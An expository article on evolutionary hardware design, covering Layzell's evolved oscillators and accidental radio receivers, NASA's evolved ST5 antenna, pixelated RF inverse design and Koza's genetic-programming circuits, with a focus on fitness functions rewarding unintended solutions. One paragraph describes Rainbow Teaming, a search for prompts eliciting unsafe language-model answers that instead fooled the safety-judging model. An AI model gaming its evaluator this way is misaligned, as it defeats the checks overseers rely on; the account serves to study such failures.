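A converter turned the frequency of any output signal above 10 millivolts into a voltage, with 25 kHz corresponding to 3 volts. After a 5-millisecond pause to let the instruments settle, the computer took 20 readings over 2 milliseconds and calculated the score:

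fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (25,000 − |25,000 − f|)

Here a is the average amplitude of the output, f is its average frequency in hertz, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings. The constant k converts hertz to volts. The last bracket is largest when f is exactly 25,000, and the ratio lowers the score of an unsteady signal. If a circuit's f was 60 Hz or less, its score was just the amplitude a, because the converter might be detecting the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

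Layzell included the amplitude term to get the search started. In preliminary trials, he had rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of real oscillation, but random circuits almost never oscillated. A loop of logic gates tends to oscillate by itself, but transistors do so only within narrow ranges of voltage and current. When no circuit in the population oscillated, selection could not favor one over another. He therefore rewarded any output, even noise. The search could then reach oscillators by way of amplifiers, since an oscillator is essentially an amplifier that feeds its output back into its own input.

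### Ten oscillators and some receivers

Ten of the 20 runs produced true oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, no oscillator evolved on real hardware had previously reached its target frequency.

Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory.

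A receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current from it. The copper tracks printed on the motherboard served as the aerial. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, which kept the faint signal from draining away. The journal that published Bird, Layzell and colleagues' *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003) had to print a correction because an editor's change had credited the researchers with making the aerial. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close and stayed high until the hand moved away or the person touched something earthed.

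Bird and Layzell attributed the receivers to the reward for amplitude. This explains how the receivers first evolved, but probably not why they scored so well. If both terms of the formula are in volts, a 50-millivolt signal earned 0.05 for its amplitude, while a perfectly steady 25 kHz signal earned 3 for its frequency, so most of a receiver's high score must have come from the frequency term. The readings covered only about 50 cycles, and a signal that wandered between 24 and 26 kHz during them would have lost only about 8% of that term.

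The formula measured the signal at the output whether or not the circuit had generated it. Layzell had foreseen this problem for mains hum, which he excluded with the 60 Hz limit, but not for radio.

### What the true oscillators depended on

The ten true oscillators did what Layzell wanted, but he and Bird could not work out how. An earlier oscillator that Thompson evolved in simulation had combined two fast oscillations to produce a slower beat, but they established that a typical one of the ten did not. When they simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real ones, the simulated circuits did not oscillate. The switches almost certainly contributed to the oscillation, but a probe could reach only their terminals.

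When the researchers replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%, enough to shift a 25 kHz oscillator to 17.5 or 32.5 kHz. Such transistors vary a great deal. Layzell's example was the BC109, whose current gain is typically 350 but can be anywhere from 200 to 800. Engineers design amplifiers that work with any gain above a minimum, which takes about four times as many external components. Nothing in Layzell's search would have favored this kind of protection if every candidate in a run used the same ten transistors.

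Some of the oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron nearby. The laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive mains filtering, so a tiny disturbance must have been enough. Once the computer had reloaded the circuit, it worked again whether or not the iron was plugged in. But it failed if the computer set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the original order left an electric charge somewhere that the circuit needed to start. Unplugging the iron may have disrupted a state that the circuit could reach only when the switches were set in that order.

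In an earlier experiment on the same board, Layzell evolved a NOT gate, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. One version worked almost perfectly without using the ground connection, which it should have needed to work at all. Current was reaching ground through the oscilloscope Layzell was using to watch the output, and the gate stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope. A simulation that represented the oscilloscope as a resistor reproduced the behaviour. Unlike the oscillators, this gate worked almost equally well with other transistors, so passing one test of portability was little evidence that a circuit would pass others.

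Other laboratories saw similar effects. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Jason Lohn, who led NASA's work on evolvable systems, recalled that researchers in some experiments had accidentally powered a circuit through a faulty wire. Replacing the wire often ruined many of the most promising circuits.

### A wrong score and a hidden condition

The receivers scored well because the fitness function rewarded something other than what Layzell wanted. The true oscillators did what he wanted, but only under conditions that nobody had specified, because nobody knew about them. A better fitness function, such as one that sampled the output for longer, might have rejected the receivers, but it would still have accepted an oscillator that depended on the order of the switches, because that oscillator's output was correct.

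Neither fault lowers the score during the search. A receiver always has computers nearby, because a computer runs the search. The receivers showed up on an oscilloscope because their signals were unsteady, but with a steadier radio source the trace would have looked right too. The fault would then appear only when someone moved the circuit away from the computers, or connected it to another circuit that needed the signal to stay regular for longer than 2 milliseconds.

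The oscillators' hidden conditions would come to light when someone copied them or connected them to other parts. An engineer who built a second copy would use different transistors and might set the switches in a different order. In a larger machine, the oscillator would probably share a power supply with other parts, which could disturb the supply whenever they switched on or off. The NOT gate lacks a path to ground, which the next part in the circuit might or might not provide. Two such parts could each pass every bench test and still fail when joined, and the test results would not show the cause.

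Lohn told Salon that some engineers would accept an evolved circuit as a black box if it worked, while others insisted on knowing what was inside, and that he couldn't really help the second group. But even engineers who accept a black box need to know the conditions under which it works. For these oscillators, an accurate interface specification would have to list the individual transistors, the switching order and the quality of the power supply, and nobody could be sure that the list was complete.

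### How common such surprises are

Researchers had long told stories like these informally. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 first-hand accounts, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Its organisers had asked others in the field for submissions and received 90. They thought the most common surprise was probably a fitness function that selected for something other than what the experimenter intended. For example, the program-repair system GenProg had to fix faulty sorting software, and its tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order.

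In another of their cases, an evolved solution passed an exhaustive test but still depended on a hidden condition. Babak Hodjat was evolving sets of rules to act as a multiplexer, which passes on whichever of its inputs a selector picks. One set seemed to have too few rules to do this. The experimenters suspected a mistake in the scoring and tested every possible case, but every answer was correct. The set relied on the order in which the software evaluated the rules.

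A multiplexer with two inputs, A and B, illustrates the principle. Written out in full, it takes four rules, because the selector can pick either input and that input can be 0 or 1. If the software stops at the first rule that applies, three are enough:

1. If the selector picks A and A is 1, output 1.
2. If the selector picks B and B is 1, output 1.
3. Otherwise, output 0.

If the software read the third rule first, the output would always be 0. The rules are correct only when read in the given order, just as Layzell's oscillator worked only when the computer set its switches in the right sequence.

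A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), adds 26 cases from the work of more than 100 researchers, mostly in other kinds of machine learning. One of the evolutionary cases is Rainbow Teaming, which searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. The fitness function was a second model's estimate of the probability that an answer was unsafe. The search found prompts that made the second model classify safe answers as unsafe, so its collection of prompts filled up with attacks that didn't work. The researchers switched to a judge model that compared answers instead of scoring them, which was harder to exploit. Evolved programs can sometimes even interfere with their own evaluation.

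Dharna and colleagues also distinguish flawed scores from weaknesses in the surroundings, but they call the boundary fuzzy. They say the evolved radio exploited its surroundings, whereas Bird and Layzell attributed it to the fitness function. Either description fits, because Layzell could have excluded the receivers by changing the score or by shielding the board from radio waves. Dharna and colleagues leave out the ten runs that produced true oscillators, which makes the search look less successful than it was.

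Neither collection can show how often such surprises happen, because people chose the cases in both for being surprising. Lehman and colleagues proposed a survey to find out. They also suggested that the scientific literature may understate the problem, because researchers usually fix the fault, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version.

### The case for leaving the search free

Bird and Layzell saw the receivers as a new kind of sensor, not just as failures. The search had built them from parts that nobody had intended for sensing, much as natural evolution made the small bones of the mammalian ear from bones that had once supported gills and jaws. They argued that no simulation could do the same, because a programmer has to decide in advance which features of the surroundings to simulate and how they affect each component. The search can use only those features, and few people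 simulating an oscillator would include radio emissions from a nearby computer.

Jon Bird and Paul Layzell argue that a device can develop a new sensor only if it exists in the physical world and its components have no fixed roles and respond to many kinds of stimulus. They knew of only one earlier example, a device demonstrated by the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask in 1958. Pask put electrodes in a dish of iron sulphate solution and passed a limited current through it. Iron threads grew where the current flowed and tended to dissolve where it didn't. He rewarded useful behaviour with more current, which let the threads grow further, and in about half a day he had trained one dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. He also grew devices that detected magnetism and acidity.

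The argument about simulation is a little too strong, because simulations also contain effects that their programmers didn't intend. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated swimming creatures, evolved by Karl Sims, that gained free energy by twitching small body parts very fast. The simulator calculated motion in time steps, using a simple method whose errors could build up when something moved quickly. But such an effect exists only in the software and can't lead to a sensor that works in the real world, so Bird and Layzell seem to be right on that narrower point.

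It is less clear how useful such sensors would be. The receivers detected a signal that nobody wanted, and selection kept them only because the fitness test scored them as oscillators. Someone who wanted a sensor would reward the detection of something useful, as Pask did, and sensitivity to the surroundings would then be an advantage. But the sensor could still depend on particular transistors or the order of the switches. Bird and Layzell accepted that these circuits do not always work in new conditions. They thought constraining the search would make its products easier to understand, but would also give up the possible advantages of unconventional designs, including new sensors.

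## NASA's evolved spacecraft antenna

Unlike Layzell, Lohn's group at NASA restricted its search heavily and tested candidates only in simulation. NASA launched the resulting antenna, a single wire bent at odd angles, on 22 March 2006 aboard the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission. It was the first computer-evolved hardware in space, according to Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*.

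### What the mission required

The satellites were about half a metre across and weighed about 25 kg with fuel. NASA planned to send them into an orbit reaching about 35,000 km, where they would measure the effects of solar activity on the Earth's magnetosphere. Each needed two antennas, one on top and one underneath, to communicate with a 34-metre dish on the ground. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, and Linden, Hornby and colleagues, in a later account, give these requirements:

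| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Gain | At least 0 dBic from 40° to 80° off the antenna's axis, all the way round |
| Standing-wave ratio when transmitting (8,470 MHz) | Below 1.2 |
| Standing-wave ratio when receiving (7,209 MHz) | Below 1.5 |
| Input impedance | 50 ohms |
| Mass | Below 165 g |
| Size | Within a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm across |

Gain is the strength of the signal in a given direction, and 0 dBic is the gain of an ideal antenna that radiates circularly polarised waves equally in every direction. The standing-wave ratio measures how much of the signal bounces back where the antenna joins the radio. A ratio of 1 means no reflection, 1.2 means about 1% of the power returns, and 1.5 means 4%. It is hard to both cover such a wide range of angles and match the radio at two well-separated frequencies.

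NASA had already hired a contractor, the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, which designed a four-wire helix by conventional methods. The mission managers had also listed "desired" gains, which rose to 4 dBic at 90° off the axis, and were willing to accept an antenna that came closer to those. The helix missed the strict gain requirement, but the managers found it acceptable.

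### Evolving instructions for one arm

Lohn and colleagues decided in advance, based on their experience with wire antennas, that their antenna would have four identical arms, each turned 90° from the next. The search therefore had to design only one arm, and they ran it with two encodings.

One was a form of genetic programming. Its genotype was a tree of commands modelled on Logo, a teaching language in which a "turtle" draws lines by moving and turning:

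- *forward(length, radius)* adds a straight wire in the current direction and moves to its far end.
- *rotate-x*, *rotate-y* and *rotate-z* change the direction by a given angle about one of the three axes.

The program started at the top of a 4-millimetre feed wire and carried out the commands from the root of the tree outwards. The arm branched wherever the tree did. The program then copied the finished arm three times. The other encoding listed the coordinates of each joint in an unbranched arm, so an arm with four segments took 12 numbers.

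The best antenna from the first search, ST5-3-10, had a much more complicated genotype than its shape required. Two rotations are enough to set the angle between one wire and the next, but the genotype's tree of commands contained up to a dozen in a row. The fitness function did not penalise the extra rotations, so a reader could not find a reason for the design in the genotype, even though its commands were readable.

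### How the team scored an antenna

For the branching antennas, the score was a product of three terms, and the search tried to make it as small as possible:

F = standing-wave term × gain term × outlier term

The standing-wave term is the product of two numbers, one for each frequency. At the transmit frequency, a ratio v above 1.15 counts as v + 2(v − 1.15), which penalises the excess heavily. A ratio between 1.1 and 1.15 is unchanged, and anything lower counts as 1.1, so the search gains nothing by reducing it further. The same rule applies at the receive frequency, with a threshold of 1.25. An antenna exactly at both of NASA's limits gets 1.3 × 2.0 = 2.6, while the best possible value is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21.

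The other two terms use the gain g in about 800 directions, spaced 5° apart, from 40° to 90° off the axis:

gain term = 1 + 0.1 × (sum of 0.5 − g over all directions where g is below 0.5)

outlier term = 1 + 0.1 × (number of directions where g is below 0.01)

The gain term falls a little with every small improvement, which gives the search the gradual path it needs. The outlier term counts the directions that fail the actual requirement. If ten directions have a gain of −0.5 dBic and the rest meet the target, each term equals 2, so together they quadruple the score. The target is 0.5 dBic rather than the 0 dBic NASA asked for because the team wanted a margin for errors in the simulation.

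The team also allowed for manufacturing errors by testing each design several times with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thickness, and keeping the worst score. Thompson had similarly planned to test each circuit on several chips. Antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

A standard program, the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, calculated the gains and standing-wave ratios. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, which made it slow to simulate, so during the search the team replaced it with an infinite flat sheet of metal. The team then checked the best designs on a sheet with the shape and size of the satellite's top. The first design took about ten hours of computing, according to SpaceNews.

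### A new orbit and a new antenna

While the first antenna was undergoing flight-qualification tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic between 0° and 40° off its axis. ST5-3-10 could not provide this, because the symmetry of its four arms cancels the signal along the axis.

Linden and colleagues report that the team changed the search to allow only antennas with one arm and no branches. A single arm avoided the cancellation, and the team had found branching antennas difficult to build precisely. Because the satellites spun about 40 times a minute, the team replaced the outlier term with one that penalised uneven gain around the axis. The new gain term set a target and a weight for each angle. The target was 2 dBic for every angle up to 80°, but at the lower frequency a shortfall at angles below 40° counted only a tenth as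 much as one between 40° and 80°.

Within a month of the change of orbit, the team had evolved and built a new antenna, ST5-33-142-7. Measurements in a test chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed that it met the requirements. The NASA summary *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* reports that the team built and tested two new designs in that month, and that NASA approved one for flight.

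The redesign was quick because most of the software stayed the same. The team could do it without knowing what each bend in ST5-3-10 was for, but someone had to recognise that no antenna with four identical arms could meet the new requirement. Otherwise the team could have run the old search indefinitely without success.

### Comparison with the conventional antenna

The team measured pairs of antennas on a model of the satellite. Two conventional helices achieved an efficiency of 38%, a helix with an evolved antenna achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. The evolved antenna also had fewer parts to build because it did not need the phasing circuit that fed the helix's wires. The team estimated that designing and building the first prototype took three person-months for the evolved antenna and five for the helix.

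These comparisons probably favour the evolved antenna somewhat. The contractor had optimised the helix for high gain between about 75° and 90° at the transmitting frequency, so measuring overall coverage puts the helix at a disadvantage. In a 2004 competition entry, Lohn, Hornby and Linden stated that the evolved antenna met the requirements and the helix did not, without mentioning that the managers had accepted the helix. In the entry's abstract, they described the two antennas as comparable in performance.

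The claim that ST5-3-10 met every requirement also rested partly on a prediction. Its measured standing-wave ratios were slightly too high, which Lohn and colleagues attributed to a mismatch in the test equipment. They expected proper matching to bring the ratios within the limits.

### Accepting a part that nobody can explain

ST5-3-10 had what Lohn and colleagues called an "unusual organic-looking structure", which expert designers would probably not have produced. NASA could still accept such antennas because it could predict and measure how they performed.

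The physics of a wire antenna is well understood, and a simulator can handle a strangely bent wire as easily as a straight one. The search could not exploit a stray capacitance or a nearby computer, since the simulation contained neither. Engineers can also use the simulator to calculate what will happen when an arm bends or a dimension changes. This gives them some of what they want from an explanation, even though they cannot assign a role to each segment.

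The antenna also has a narrow interface. It connects to the radio at one point and otherwise acts only through the pattern of waves it sends and receives. Unlike the response of Thompson's tone detector, its response doesn't depend on what happened earlier, because it has no internal memory. A test chamber can therefore cover most of the conditions that matter, which are two frequency bands and a few hundred directions. The satellite's body also affects the pattern, so it was important to measure the antennas on a model of the satellite.

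Linden and colleagues concluded that evolutionary design could be useful wherever a fast and accurate simulator exists. Their second example was an antenna for TDRS-C, a NASA communications satellite that was to carry an array of 46 elements. They fixed the general form, a row of crossed wires, and used an evolutionary algorithm and a hill climber to set the sizes and spacings. The original plan had two kinds of element, but the search found a single design that met both specifications, and laboratory measurements agreed well with the simulation. Analogue circuits also have good simulators, but many more of their components interact.

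### Pixelated radio hardware

Engineers now use similar searches to design the metal structures that connect transistors and antennas in radio equipment. They divide an area into a grid of pixels, each of which either contains metal or is empty. They then start from the desired behaviour and search for a layout that produces it, an approach known as inverse design.

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University is among the best known in this field, and at least some of its work is evolutionary. In *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas* (2024), Karahan, Shao and Sengupta used a genetic algorithm to design an antenna by filling a grid of 12 by 12 pixels. Fully simulating every candidate would have taken too long, so they replaced the simulator in the fitness function with a neural network that predicted its results. They trained the network on 300,000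 fast simulations and 128,000 accurate ones. It could score a population of about 4,000 layouts in less than a second, and 100 generations took about two minutes.

When a neural network scores the layouts, one can score well only because the network's prediction is wrong. Simulating or measuring the finished design guards against this. Other groups have built working amplifiers with structures designed this way. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm and a neural network to search a grid of 15 by 15 pixels, which has 2^225 possible layouts. The resulting structure combines the outputs of the transistors in a Doherty amplifier, a type that stays efficient below full power. *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier with Pixelated Output Combiner* (2026) reports measurements on two prototypes built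 by the same approach, and *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) reports a measured output of about 25 watts. An engineer can connect such a combiner to transistors without explaining its layout, because measurements at its three ports describe how it will affect them.

Some methods are only partly evolutionary or not evolutionary at all. *Compact bandpass pixelated microwave filters with short-circuited stubs via inverse design* (Gomez, Jia and colleagues, 2025) combined genetic algorithms with random mutation and a binary search over the pixels. *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) generates layouts with a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. A $10 million wireless chip project led by Sengupta was to use mainly reinforcement learning and diffusion models,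 according to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025).

### Explaining a layout after the search

Sengupta said of the group's unusual designs, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," in a university news release that Wireless Design Online published as *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (2025). He added that the system produces faulty arrangements, which human designers still have to correct. Correcting them is difficult when nobody can tell which part of a layout causes the fault.

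A language model may be able to help. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 layouts as grids of text characters and asked it for an equivalent circuit, a network of familiar components that would behave the same way. The model had no calculator or simulator, though the prompt included reference values for simple shapes. It traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts, except that it missed one isolated tile.

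Its numerical predictions were less reliable. On eight layouts from a genetic algorithm, the average error in its impedance predictions was 0.30, compared with 0.76 for guessing 50 ohms every time. It placed features about 16% too low in frequency and misjudged the intended frequency of all five 40 GHz designs. Most of the error came from the circuits it proposed rather than its arithmetic.

Zhou and Sengupta then gave the model seven evolved designs that had failed their specifications. It could change up to twelve tiles in each and request five simulations. It improved all seven, and five then met their specifications. The researchers did not try random edits or an ordinary optimiser with the same budget, so a simple search might have repaired as many.

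One repair is better evidence that the model's explanation was right. The model identified a block of metal as a plate connected only to ground, and proposed changing two tiles to connect it to the signal path, where it would add capacitance. The model predicted that this would reduce the loss from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and in simulation the loss fell to 0.46.

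## Analogue circuits from genetic programming

Analogue circuits work with continuously varying voltages, and engineers have a good simulator for them. In the 1990s John Koza's group at Stanford University began using it to evolve circuits with very little human guidance. By 2004 the group had matched or improved on 21 patented inventions, but chip companies did not use the method to decide how a circuit's components should connect.

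Engineers call the pattern of components and connections a circuit's topology, and the choice of component values its sizing. Koza, Bennett and colleagues (1997) evolved both at once for eight kinds of circuit. For each kind, they gave the computer little more than the number of inputs and outputs, the types of component available and the fitness function. The first or second run produced a satisfactory design for every problem.

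### Growing a circuit from a wire

Koza's genotype is a program that builds a circuit. It starts from an embryo, a minimal circuit containing the signal source, the load that receives the output and usually a single wire that the program may change. The program is a tree of functions, each of which acts on one spot in the growing circuit:

- Some functions turn a wire into a resistor, capacitor, inductor or transistor, and a branch of arithmetic below them sets its value.
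- Others change the connections, for example by duplicating a component in series or in parallel, or by joining a point to ground.
- A third group stops development at that spot.

Crossover replaces a branch of one tree with a branch of another. Each branch is a complete set of building instructions, so the offspring still describes a circuit, although it may be a useless one. The group scored the finished circuits in a modified version of SPICE, the standard circuit simulator.

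A low-pass filter, one of the eight circuits, shows how such a search can progress gradually. Suppose the filter must pass frequencies below 1,000 Hz and block those above 2,000 Hz. The source supplies 2 volts, and the source and the load each have a resistance of 1,000 ohms, so a plain wire delivers 1 volt to the load at every frequency. A perfect filter would deliver 1 volt at low frequencies and nothing at high ones. The table gives the output, in millivolts, of four circuits with hand-chosen component values, and each circuit's total error across four test frequencies.

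| Circuit | 500 Hz | 1,000 Hz | 2,000 Hz | 4,000 Hz | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wire | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| One capacitor to ground | 954 | 847 | 623 | 370 | 1,192 |
| Two capacitors and an inductor | 998 | 910 | 265 | 34 | 391 |
| Four capacitors and three inductors | 1,000 | 988 | 49 | 0 | 61 |

Each larger circuit has a smaller error, so selection can favour a filter that is only partly built. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) reports that the best circuit in a random first generation often has only a few working parts. Koza's search for a low-pass filter arrived at a ladder, with inductors along the signal path and capacitors leading from it to ground like rungs. George Campbell of AT&T had patented that design in 1917.

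These searches needed a lot of computing for their time. In the 1990s the group evolved most of its circuits on a parallel computer with 64 processors. By 2002 it had a 1,000-processor machine that was about 70 times as fast, and its runs took 3.4 days on average.

### Patents as a measure of success

The other circuits in the 1997 set were an amplifier, a temperature sensor, a voltage reference, a robot controller, a circuit that identifies the source of a signal, one that computes a mathematical function, and a crossover filter, which divides sound between a large and a small loudspeaker.

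Engineers could recognise several of the evolved circuits. Besides Campbell's ladder, Koza lists filter sections that Otto Zobel patented in 1925, Wilhelm Cauer's elliptic filter from the 1930s, and an amplifier containing a standard gain stage and a pair of transistors in Sidney Darlington's 1953 arrangement. *Synthesis of a Crossover Filter* reports that evolution had also divided that filter's design problem into parts. An engineer can immediately divide circuits like these into functional parts, using theory that existed long before the search.

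Others did the same job as a patented circuit in an unfamiliar way. Of the 21 matches by 2003, 11 would have infringed the original patent and ten would not. In 2010 Koza wrote that most matches were new solutions. One of these was a circuit that outputs the cube of its input voltage. Koza's group said it was more accurate than the patented version, but that nobody understood how it worked. It contained a transistor that did nothing.

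Koza called a result "human-competitive" if it met any one of eight criteria. It could:

- match or improve on a patented invention, or be patentable itself;
- equal a result that was new when a scientific journal published it;
- equal an entry in an archive kept by recognised experts;
- deserve publication regardless of how it was made;
- equal the latest human solution to a long-standing problem;
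- equal something that its field once considered an achievement;
- solve a problem of indisputable difficulty;
- hold its own in a regulated contest against people or their programs.

Koza counted 76 such results by 2010, in fields from quantum computing to lens design. *Human-Competitive Awards 2004* lists four criteria for the field's annual prize, which has a narrower test. The criterion on patents requires an invention that would be patentable today, so reinventing Campbell's ladder would not satisfy it.

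The patent results are good evidence that the search can find designs that once required a human inventor, but weaker evidence that anyone should use those designs. A patent office judges a written description, and none of Koza's eight criteria requires that a circuit work after manufacture or that anyone be able to explain it.

### Reusing sub-circuits

A ladder filter repeats the same pattern, but an ordinary program tree must spell out every repetition. Koza addressed this with the automatically defined function, a subroutine that evolves along with the program that calls it. If the subroutine builds one inductor and one capacitor, the main program can build a six-part ladder by calling it three times. The search then has to find the pattern only once, and a single mutation in the subroutine changes all three sections. A reader also has less to decipher.

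Reusing instructions does not, however, make the resulting sub-circuits independent. A simple filter made of one resistor and one capacitor passes 71% of the voltage at a certain frequency. Two in a row would pass 50% if neither affected the other, but two identical ones connected directly pass only 33%, because the second draws current from the first. Engineers often put a buffer amplifier between such stages so they can treat each as a module. An automatically defined function has declared inputs in the program, but the circuit it builds can behave differently in different places.

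Koza's group left out these subroutines when it evolved counterparts of six circuits patented after 2000. *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, by Koza, Jones and colleagues, explains that the group wanted to show what the method could do with "clean hands", meaning with as little human knowledge of electronics as possible. All 11 full runs still succeeded, so circuits of this size didn't require explicit reuse.

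The group conceded that designing without known parts doesn't matter to a practising engineer, who would not reinvent them for every job. For its next project, a commercial amplifier, it added functions that insert standard two-transistor sub-circuits, such as current mirrors, which copy a current from one place to another. It also rejected circuits that drew huge currents or had no connection to the input, output or power supply.

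### Why chip designers did not trust the results

The amplifier project also needed a much more demanding fitness function. Earlier ones had rarely combined more than four measurements, while a commercial data sheet usually specifies a dozen or more. Koza and colleagues used 16 and found them hard to weigh against one another. For example, if gain, distortion and bias (an unwanted constant voltage) count equally, a plain wire scores very well because it has no distortion or bias, even though it doesn't amplify. A wire was a good starting point for a filter, but here almost any single change to it worsens the score, so the search can get stuck.

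A real amplifier must also work across its full range of operating conditions. The group's example was a circuit that has to work between −40°C and 105°C, with a supply voltage 10% too high or too low, and with components that differ from their nominal values by 25%. Testing three temperatures instead of one triples the computing time, and every further condition multiplies it again.

McConaghy and Gielen had worked on design software for the chip industry. In *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD* (2005), they reported that nobody in industry was using genetic programming to design circuit topologies, and that engineers would be very surprised to hear it called a success.

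Much of their explanation concerns the cost of a mistake. To make a chip, a manufacturer produces a set of masks, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the finished chip fails, the designer has to start again, and the company loses both the masks and time in the market. Thompson could load another string into his reprogrammable chip after a failure, but a designer of fixed analogue chips has to justify a circuit before anyone makes it.

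Conventional circuit topologies protect against manufacturing variation in ways that a specification doesn't mention. A component's value may vary by 10–20% from chip to chip, but matching components on the same chip differ by only 1–2%. Designers therefore make an amplifier's gain depend on the ratio of two matched transistors, which hardly changes if both are off by 15% in the same direction. If an evolved amplifier's gain depended on a single resistor, a 15% error in that resistor would make the gain 15% off, yet the two circuits could earn the same score in a simulation that uses nominal values.

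McConaghy and Gielen also warned that "SPICE can lie". Its transistor models were known to be poor in some operating regions, so experienced designers avoided those regions. An evolutionary search can enter them and produce circuits that work only in the simulator. Other high-scoring circuits are physically impractical, such as those with too many long, narrow transistors. An engineer can add a rule to exclude each kind of flawed circuit, but only after noticing it, and then has to run the search again.

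Thorough testing would remove some of these circuits, but the two researchers calculated what it would have cost in 2005:

8 operating conditions × 10 random manufacturing samples × 1 minute = 80 minutes per design

Including the stray effects of the chip's physical layout makes evaluating each design take about ten times longer, or 800 minutes. A hard problem may require evaluating 100 million designs, which would take 1,000 computers 80 million minutes, or 152 years.

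Koza expected growing computer power to produce more and better results, as it had since the 1980s. McConaghy and Gielen replied that smaller transistors make computers faster but also make circuits harder to simulate. For example, modelling electrical noise in the silicon could take 120 times as much computing. Their figure of 152 years is out of date, since a cluster 10,000 times as powerful would finish the same calculation in under six days. But a modern chip needs a more detailed calculation, and more computing does not correct a faulty transistor model or explain the resulting design.

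An unfamiliar design can still be a good one. Harold Black applied for a patent on the negative-feedback amplifier in 1928 and waited more than nine years for it, because the idea contradicted what engineers believed. The British patent office treated it like a perpetual motion machine. Koza's group later evolved the same idea from a statement of Black's problem. But Black could explain the principle, and AT&T had 70 of the amplifiers working in one building, whereas an evolved circuit comes with no explanation or record of use.

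### Evolving combinations of trusted parts

McConaghy and colleagues responded with MOJITO, a system that combines only building blocks analogue designers already know from textbooks, so the search no longer invents sub-circuits. The version described in *Simultaneous Multi-Topology Multi-Objective Sizing Across Thousands of Analog Circuit Topologies* could produce 3,528 kinds of operational amplifier, a general-purpose amplifier used in many larger circuits.

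Solido Design Automation's patent application, *Trustworthy Structural Synthesis and Expert Knowledge Extraction*, explains how three kinds of block fit together. An atomic block is a single component, such as a transistor. A compound block contains several smaller blocks with fixed connections. A flexible block offers a choice of alternatives. To count the possible circuits, or topologies, one multiplies the options within a compound block and adds those within a flexible one. If an amplifier has four possible input sections, three possible loads, and either no second stage or one of five, there are 4 × 3 × (1 + 5) = 72 topologies. Adding one more family of amplifiers to the real library raised its total from 3,528 to 101,904.

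The genotype is a list of choices and electrical settings. A single choice can replace every transistor of one type with its opposite, which would take many coordinated changes if the search edited the wiring directly. Because the settings are currents and voltages, the software can check whether each transistor is in its intended operating region before running a simulation. It also uses these settings to look up the transistor sizes.

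*Trustworthy Genetic Programming-Based Synthesis of Analog Circuit Topologies* (McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues, 2011) calls the resulting circuits "trustworthy by construction". A designer can say what each block in one of these circuits is for, and the search is much faster because it doesn't have to rediscover standard blocks such as the current mirror. But the guarantee covers only the structure. A familiar amplifier with badly chosen transistor sizes can still fail, so the system still has to simulate its candidates. A later version, described in *Variation-Aware Structural Synthesis of Analog Circuits*, includes manufacturing variation in the search and scores designs partly by yield, the proportion of chips that meet the specification. One run returned 78,643 designs with different compromises between power, area, performance and yield.

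Solido Design Automation acknowledges that the building-block approach handles only problems that analogue designers have already tackled, so it loses the flexibility that made Koza's work remarkable. Koza could switch from filters to temperature sensors by changing the fitness function, whereas somebody must first supply MOJITO with a suitable library.

McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues (2007), in *Genetic Programming with Reuse of Known Designs*, tried to recover some of the lost novelty. Their search could depart from the known blocks, but it tracked each departure and favoured it only if it improved performance. A designer could then concentrate on the one unfamiliar part of a mostly familiar circuit. This seems a sensible compromise, though the designer still has to work out whether that part is safe.

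The group also used evolution to explain circuits. It applied genetic programming to simulation results for an existing amplifier, looking for short formulas that predicted the amplifier's performance. One of them was:

phase margin = 90.5 + 190.6 × (i₁ / v₁) + 22.2 × (i₂ / v₂)

Phase margin measures how far an amplifier is from unwanted oscillation, and the other symbols are currents and voltages that the designer sets. This formula and five others, for different properties, had errors below 10%. An engineer can use the phase margin formula to see which settings make the amplifier more stable, but it may fail outside the range of the simulations it was fitted to. In *Automated extraction of expert knowledge in analog topology selection and sizing*, McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues extracted similar formulas from thousands of evolved designs, along with a decision tree for choosing a suitable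 topology from a specification.

### Analogue synthesis in 2026

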